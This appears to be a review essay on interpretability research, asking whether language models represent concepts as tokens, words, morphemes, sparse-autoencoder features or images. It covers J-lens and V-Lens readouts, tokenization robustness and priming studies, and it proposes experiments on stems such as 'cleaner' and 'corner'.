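To see how many features correspond to words, Gurnee and colleagues calculated each feature's J-lens scores for the whole vocabulary and measured how peaked they were. They used excess kurtosis:

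$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar{s})^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar{s})^2\big]\big)^2} - 3$$

Here $s$ is a token's score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. $\kappa$ is 0 for normally distributed scores and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. It would be about 995 if one token out of 1,000 scored 1 and the others 0, and −2 if half scored 1 and half 0.

| What the feature responds to | $\kappa$ | Top tokens in the J-lens |
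|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits and ranges | 20.9 | "limits", "Limit", "lím" |
| The first digit of a page range in a citation | 0.5 | Unrelated |
| The variable in a loop that counts down | 0.3 | Unrelated |
| Section headings in academic papers | 0.3 | Unrelated |

The feature for limits responds to phrases like "strictly positive", even when the model isn't about to write "limit", so the word is a good label for it. The other three features are easy to describe in a phrase, but their top tokens don't show what they do.

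A peaked readout can also mean that a feature makes the model write a certain token next. With those features excluded, the share of the dictionary that passed the researchers' threshold for being peaked was highest in the middle layers, at about 15 per cent. Many of the remaining features deal with syntax and formatting, and most aren't what people would call ideas, so the result doesn't mean that 85 per cent of a model's ideas can't be put into words.

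Some features may be better units than tokens. In part of the network, the feed-forward layers amplified the features with the most peaked readouts even more than they amplified the J-lens directions. The researchers think these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because each J-lens direction has to match a single token.

Features depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, and this is a serious problem. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape, and there are ten of each. A dictionary of 20 features can learn the ten colours and ten shapes, and uses two features for each object. A dictionary of 100 can learn every combination, such as "red square", and uses only one. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, so the larger dictionary would tend to learn the combinations,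 although the model still works with colours and shapes. In practice, a broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrow ones in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. The figure of 15 per cent could therefore change with the size of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues warn that features don't necessarily divide up the model's representations the way the model does.

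### Categories and relations

A list of words can also make one thing look like many. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its J-lens readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read 80-word lists from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words it hadn't reached yet. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words it had read at any time. When a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the readout after the first colour.

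Most likely, the model was representing the category, and the J-lens could show this only by listing the category's members. Someone counting words would find 80 items, though the model may have represented only one.

The choice of unit affects estimates of how much a model has in mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that about 25 token directions were typically active at once. In their external commentary on the paper, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare this with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. They suggest that reading the model through its output tokens may inflate the number, because several tokens can describe the same object or scene. They think what the model has in mind might be better understood as a single "state of mind".

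Relations between concepts are even harder to read from a list. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model may be representing the fact that a spider has eight legs, or it may be representing the legs of eight spiders. Adding the directions together doesn't help, because "dog bites man" would get the same vector as "man bites dog".

To distinguish the two sentences, a model must record who bites whom in some other way. It could use one direction for a dog that bites and another for a dog that is bitten, or it could keep the information at separate token positions. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models add this kind of structure, but the J-lens can't show it. Phrase readouts can identify some relations, but even a good phrase doesn't show how the model stores them.

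### Concepts as pictures

Token directions may be important because a language model can act only by producing tokens. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models able to generate images could also develop a visual part to the representations they reason with. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied six models that produce both text and images. They found that the image generators could depict concepts from vectors the models had formed while reading text, though they didn't test the prediction directly.

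The V-Lens takes the vector at a word and adjusts its average and spread to suit the layer where it will go. It then substitutes this vector for the one for "thing" in a request such as "a photo of a thing", and the model draws the result. For example, when asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answered "Africa" without mentioning elephants, but the vector at "animal" produced a picture of an elephant.

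Pictures can separate concepts that share a word, such as the two meanings of "seal", which the token alone can't distinguish. Given a sentence about a whiskered seal and a red wax seal, a model could draw the right kind of seal from each occurrence. The four models that draw by diffusion (gradually turning noise into an image) got both meanings right for 12.5 to 15 of 20 such words, averaged over two sentence orders, compared with about six to eight expected by chance.

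Braun and colleagues also applied text lenses to the vectors they had drawn. The table shows how many two-step questions revealed the hidden object. A text lens succeeded if it ranked the first token of the object's name among its top ten tokens, and the table gives results for the most successful lens they tried.

| Model | Last word of the description: pictures | Text | Best later token: pictures | Text |
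|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 1 | 5 of 15 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 | 12 of 15 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 4 | 13 of 14 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 | 1 of 12 | 8 |

Pictures did much better than text at the last word of the description, but text did at least as well at later tokens in three of the four models. At later tokens in HunyuanImage-3.0, the text lens found the object in eight questions and pictures found it in only one. An auditor who used only one method would have missed concepts that the other could find.

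The comparison somewhat favours pictures over text. Three other models judged each picture by choosing its main subject from a few options, while a text label is chosen from the entire vocabulary. A vector also passes through more of the model before it becomes a picture. BAGEL receives it at layer 8 of 28, so later layers might derive "elephant" from a vector that only summarised the description. This explanation is weaker for Show-o2, which receives the vector at its last layer. There, the text lenses may do badly because a vector so close to the output mostly predicts the next word.

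The V-Lens also gives some evidence about how models join properties to objects. After a text said that a car was bright red and then referred to it as "it", Show-o2 could not draw a car of the right colour from the vector at "it" alone. When the researchers put the vectors for "red" and "it" into separate places in the request "a photo of a plain thing", Show-o2 drew the right object in both of its possible colours for five of eight new objects. HunyuanImage-3.0 did so for three of seven, and the other two models for one and none. The request's wording prompts the model to apply the colour to the object, so this doesn't show that the model had already joined them. But it suggests that "red car" may be spread over two positions, in which case a method that reads one vector at a time would miss it.

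Pictures also have limits. Braun and colleagues didn't show that the V-Lens can reliably read numbers, relations or abstract ideas, so it doesn't help with the example of the spider and its eight legs.

### Features that depend on the reader

Even a well-chosen feature may not mean the same thing everywhere in a model. A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) listed 25 tokens from each vector, taking into account the effects of the layers in between.

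In GPT-2 Small, the encoder list contained 39.3 per cent of the tokens that activated a feature most strongly, but 2.0 per cent of the tokens that the feature made more likely. The decoder list contained 26.4 per cent of the first group and 15.2 per cent of the second. A label based on the tokens that activate a feature can therefore be a poor description of how the feature affects the model's output.

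Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads only part of a feature. They approximated a later layer's response to a feature $v$ by a matrix that they forced to be a product of two smaller ones:

$$\text{response} \approx W v, \qquad W = BA$$

$A$ reduces the feature's vector from 768 numbers to 64, and $B$ turns those into a response. The researchers fitted such a matrix for each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 features from each earlier layer. Matrices for the same later layer overlapped much more than those for different later layers, and the overlap declined as the later layers got further apart. The researchers conclude that each layer reads features through its own small set of directions.

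If they are right, a feature may not have a single meaning. One layer might use a feature for Paris as a sign that the text is about France, while another uses it as a sign that the text is about a capital city. Removing the part of the feature that one layer uses might not affect the other layer.

However, their measure of overlap compares the column spaces of the matrices. These depend on $B$, which determines what a layer writes, whereas $A$ determines what it reads. Suppose two layers each use a single direction:

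$$W_1 = b_1 a^\top \qquad W_2 = b_2 a^\top$$

Both layers read the same part of the feature, the part along $a$, but the measure gives an overlap of zero if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are at right angles. The results are therefore good evidence that layers respond to features in different ways, but weak evidence that they read different parts. Comparing the row spaces, which depend on $A$, would test the hypothesis more directly. The researchers also chose the limit of 64 themselves and tested only one small model.

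### The case for words

Linguists and psychologists disagree about what a word is and whether people store words whole, but English speakers agree well enough about what "spider" means. Two researchers can check whether the same readout contains "spider" and predict what should happen if they swap it for "ant". When researchers made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. With a learned feature, a researcher first has to work out what it stands for, and another might reasonably choose a different name.

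Reading words with the J-lens also takes little compute, while a V-Lens picture takes 9 to 110 seconds to produce and training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute.

The strongest argument for using words as units is that interventions on them often work, and one intervention can work for many questions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength.

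At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, but none of 48 worked for numbers. A country name such as "France" is therefore a good unit for intervening on this model, but a number word such as "four" apparently isn't. The model may handle small numbers without using token directions, or its directions for numbers may differ from those of the number tokens.

Token directions also seem to matter most for the kind of processing that safety researchers want to read. The researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, sparing the words the model was likely to say next. When they did this over enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and judge grammaticality about as well as before. Words are therefore a sensible place to start when looking for unspoken steps in a model's reasoning, but they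 are less promising for behaviour that has become automatic, which could include harmful behaviour if training had reinforced it enough.

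## How can one test whether a unit is one the model uses?

Psycholinguists have spent fifty years designing experiments that separate the effects of a word's parts from those of its spelling, meaning and frequency. Researchers who study models can use these designs, but they have less reason to adopt the results, because models acquire their units differently from people.

### What carries over from people to models

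A child has to work out from speech where words and morphemes begin and end, but a model's tokenizer makes the first cuts before training starts, and the model can't change them. If "corner" is one token, the input doesn't contain its separate letters, so the model can't strip "-er" from them. An ordinary transformer also passes every token through the same layers, however rare the token is, so there are no reaction times to measure. Researchers have to measure probabilities or vectors instead, and these may not behave like reaction times.

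Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, compared people and models on invented Italian words. In one experiment, the task was to choose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning to a real word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"). fastText, a much simpler program that builds a word's vector from overlapping strings of letters, matched individual people's choices 66 per cent of the time. The five language models matched them 49 to 59 per cent of the time, and only one result was significantly above chance. When the choice was between two real words, the best models did about as well as fastText.

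Tokenization may be part of the reason. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian suffix, but *silargloipe* into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". The comparison also favours fastText, because the original experimenters used fastText to choose the words. People disagreed so much that even a program that always gave the more popular answer would have matched them only about 71 per cent of the time. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that models share people's sensitivity to parts of words.

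The case for borrowing the designs is stronger. "Cleaner" and "clean" share a stem, but they also share letters and much of their meaning, which confounds comparisons of vectors as much as measurements of people's response times. Embick and colleagues describe the usual controls: pairs related only in meaning, such as "hit" and "kick", and pairs related only in form, such as "bail" and "boil". Another design uses rhyme. "Dough" rhymes with "snow", but not with "snowed" or "code". If hearing "dough" affected recognition of "snowed" and "code" differently, listeners would probably be separating "snow" from its ending.

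Experiments on models need an extra control for shared tokens, which can make words seem more alike than they are. But researchers can also split the same word in several places, or delete part of its representation, and see what changes. I think researchers should treat the findings about people as hypotheses and add these manipulations to the experimental designs.

### Cutting the same word differently

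If a model uses whole words, its treatment of a word shouldn't depend much on where the tokenizer cuts it. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution". A vocabulary that has a token for the whole word might also allow "re" + "v" + "ol" + "ution", or ten single letters. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are two token sequences that spell the same text and $f$ is the model's output, tokenization invariance means that:

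$$f(t_1) \approx f(t_2)$$

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models are largely robust to such changes in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages on six benchmarks. The table shows how far the average score fell relative to the score with normal tokens.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
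|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 21% |

Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. That might mean the models represent whole words less robustly in those languages, but they have usually been trained on less text in them too.

A model that passes this test may not be using words, because it could have rebuilt the tokenizer's usual tokens or relied on the rest of the text. It may also fail only because it is unfamiliar with the new cuts. For example, random cuts reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8 per cent on tasks such as counting letters, but after further training on randomly cut text, its accuracy hardly depended on the cuts.

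Where a word is split can also affect how a model interprets it. *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (2021) describes words that BERT, an early language model, misinterpreted, but that a version given morphemes interpreted correctly. For example, "superbizarre" begins with the letters of "superb", which gave BERT a misleading clue. This suggests that morphemes help a model that receives them, but it doesn't show that a model finds them by itself.

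Comparing vectors would be more informative than comparing answers. A researcher could take "revolution" cut in the two ways above and "evolution" cut into "e" + "v" + "ol" + "ution", which shares three tokens with one of those versions. If the vectors for the two versions of "revolution" were closer to each other than either was to the vector for "evolution", the model would have a representation that stays similar when the tokens change. It could still represent only the spelling, so researchers would need to combine this test with others.

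### Frequency with the parts held constant

The study of phrases like "pick up" by Houghton and colleagues compares models' vectors for "up" across phrases of different frequency. In common phrases, the vector looks less like that of the ordinary "up". Tokenization can't explain this difference, because "up" is the same token in every phrase.

Their analysis does not seem to hold the verb's frequency constant. Let $c$ be the number of times a verb occurs with "up" and $d$ the number of times it occurs without it. They estimated the effect of $\log c$ while holding predictability, $\log(c/d)$, constant. Suppose a verb occurs 1,000 times with "up" and 4,000 times without it. A phrase that is ten times as common but equally predictable must contain a verb that occurs 10,000 times with "up" and 40,000 times without it, so the verb is also ten times as common.

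To hold $d$ constant instead, we can rearrange the terms. If $a$ and $b$ are the effects of frequency and predictability on the classifier's score, then, ignoring their interaction:

$$a\log c + b\log(c/d) = (a+b)\log c - b\log d$$

The effect of phrase frequency with $d$ held constant is therefore $a+b$. Both $a$ and $b$ were negative in all four text models in the main experiment, so the conclusion still holds. In the follow-up that included words like "cup", $b$ was positive for one of the small models, so the result for that model is less certain.

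The researchers also tested Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. The part that writes the transcript showed the same two effects, even after the researchers controlled for how long the speaker took to say "up". The part that processes the sound showed no clear effect of frequency in its last layer.

People notice "up" fastest in moderately common phrases and more slowly in rare or very common ones. The text models' scores generally fell as frequency rose, which matches only the slowdown between moderately common and very common phrases.

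A frequency effect shows that a model's state depends on how often the whole phrase or word appeared in training, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate entry for the whole. The same is true of frequency effects in people.

### Why priming works differently in a model

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested repetition priming, in which the same word comes back later. Fifteen models sorted words into living and nonliving things. Each of 182 target words appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between, and the researchers measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer increased:

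$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect})$$

In the seven base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, this preference rose by 5.0 to 6.9 between the first and fourth appearance, and the gap between appearances made no difference. Most of the instruction-tuned models improved less, and two got worse. People doing the same task got faster, from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and improved more on rare words, whereas the models showed no effect of word frequency.

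However, the models' own earlier answers were in the context. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, the average gain in the base models shrank to 0.7, about 15 per cent of its original value, so the earlier answers probably caused most of the priming. Attention to earlier appearances of the word also played a part. In the Llama base model, switching off the ten attention heads most closely associated with priming cut the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off random heads cut it only to 6.12.

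Priming within one text is weak evidence that two words share a stored part, because the prime stays in the text and the model's attention can copy from it. In experiments with people, the prime disappears from the screen and can then affect them only through memory. Priming can also alter the model's processing that researchers want to observe. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that priming a grammatical structure moved the peak concentration of grammar-related neurons into the deepest layers. Processing the two words in separate runs and comparing their vectors is safer, because neither word can influence the other.

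### Cleaner, corner and brothel in a model

The priming experiment that compared "cleaner", "corner" and "brothel" could be adapted as follows, though this version is a proposal and has not been published.

The experiment would use about 50 pairs of each type, plus pairs related only in meaning, such as "janitor" and "clean". The model would receive each longer word once split after the apparent stem ("clean" + "er", "corn" + "er", "broth" + "el") and once split elsewhere ("cle" + "aner", "cor" + "ner", "bro" + "thel"). The experiment could include only words whose pieces are all in the model's vocabulary. Where possible, the model would also receive the word as a single token.

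Each word and each stem would appear at the end of the same short sentence, in a separate run. The researcher would take the vector at its last token, subtract the average vector for all the words, and calculate how much more similar the word $w$ is to its stem $b$ than to unrelated stems $u$ of similar length and frequency:

$$s(w,b) = \cos(h_w, h_b) - \operatorname{mean}_u \cos(h_w, h_u)$$

The table shows what to expect if the model uses each kind of unit. The two morpheme columns distinguish a model that splits off anything that looks like a suffix from one that splits only true complex words.

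| Pair | Token | Morpheme, by spelling | True morpheme | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaner, clean | High only if "clean" is a token | High | High | Similar to "janitor" |
| corner, corn | High only if "corn" is a token | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| brothel, broth | High only if "broth" is a token | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| janitor, clean | Some, from meaning | Some, from meaning | Some, from meaning | Some, from meaning |

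In the last three columns, the position of the cut shouldn't matter. To estimate the effect of a true shared stem, the researcher would subtract the effects of meaning and spelling:

$$s(\text{cleaner}, \text{clean}) - s(\text{janitor}, \text{clean}) - s(\text{brothel}, \text{broth})$$

With invented values of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, this leaves 0.15. The calculation assumes that the effects are additive and that people rate "janitor" and "cleaner" as equally close in meaning to "clean".

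Models join tokens in their first few layers, so I'd expect the token pattern there and something closer to the whole-word pattern later. If "corner" resembled "corn" for a few layers in between, however it was tokenized, that would be the closest parallel to human readers, who recognize "corn" faster after seeing "corner" only if "corner" appears very briefly. The single-token version would be especially informative, because its input has no separate token for "corn".

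Models sometimes fail to join the pieces of a word that was forcibly cut, as with "advance" + "d", and this failure could look like evidence that the model's units are tokens. The experiment should therefore also include words that the tokenizer normally cuts in these places. English also has a limited number of words like "corner", and testing more models wouldn't increase it.

### Swaps and new contexts

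Even a clear pattern in this experiment wouldn't show that later layers use the stem. To test that, a researcher could remove the direction for "clean" from both "cleaner" and "janitor" and then ask the model what each person does. If the model uses the stem, its answers about cleaners should become less accurate than its answers about janitors.

Interventions need their own controls. Gong and colleagues used random directions to show that a swap does more than disturb the model, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the concept's general category. Replacing "black hole" with "neutron star" might make every astronomy answer more likely, including the one counted as a success. A same-category control would insert "white dwarf" instead and check how often the answer for neutron stars still appears.

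Neither control shows whether the model uses "black hole" as one item. One way to test this would be to remove the part of the phrase's direction that the directions for "black" and "hole" can reproduce, and swap only the rest:

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v_{\text{black hole}} - \operatorname{proj}_{\{v_{\text{black}},\, v_{\text{hole}}\}}\, v_{\text{black hole}}$$

If the rest still changed the answer in the right way, the model would be using something those two directions don't supply. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret because the derived directions are approximate.

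A direction should also work in texts other than the ones it came from. Gong and colleagues' directions pass a version of this test, because they come from a sentence about Paris and affect answers about other subjects. Houghton and colleagues used a related check when they measured how much of a word's vector is specific to its use as a noun or a verb. They divided the texts in half and estimated this remainder separately in each half. If the true remainder is $\gamma$ and the two estimates contain independent noise, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, then:

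$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \gamma+\varepsilon_1,\; \gamma+\varepsilon_2\rangle = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2$$

The squared length of a single estimate would also include the noise. If $\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$ is 4 and the noise has an average squared length of 3, one estimate would give 7 on average, while comparing the halves would give 4.

They also tested whether a classifier could use the remainder to tell whether a given noun was being used as a subject or an object. The classifier was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time in two models, and 50 to 52 per cent when they shuffled the labels. The remainder therefore contains information about the noun's grammatical role, though these checks don't show that the model relies on it.

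### Detecting a unit and naming it

A unit can pass all these tests without having a name. Oskin distinguishes detection (what a unit responds to) from naming (whether its output decodes to a word). Many units in his transformer detected something specific but had no name. Part of the difficulty comes from the readout method, since correcting for each layer let him see abstract steps several layers earlier than he could with the logit lens.

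Being able to name a unit doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, intervening on the J-lens direction for "gcd" had no effect on Qwen's answers. So it makes sense to test whether a unit affects the output before looking for a word to describe it.

Oskin's work also suggests that the number of units behind a concept depends on training. In one version of his model, a concept involved 562 units. When he added a penalty for units that are active together, the concept moved to a single unit, and the model still predicted text about as well. He did not measure whether the penalty made the model worse at combining concepts in new ways. Models that predict text about equally well can evidently differ in whether a concept is a single unit, so researchers would need to repeat these tests for each model.
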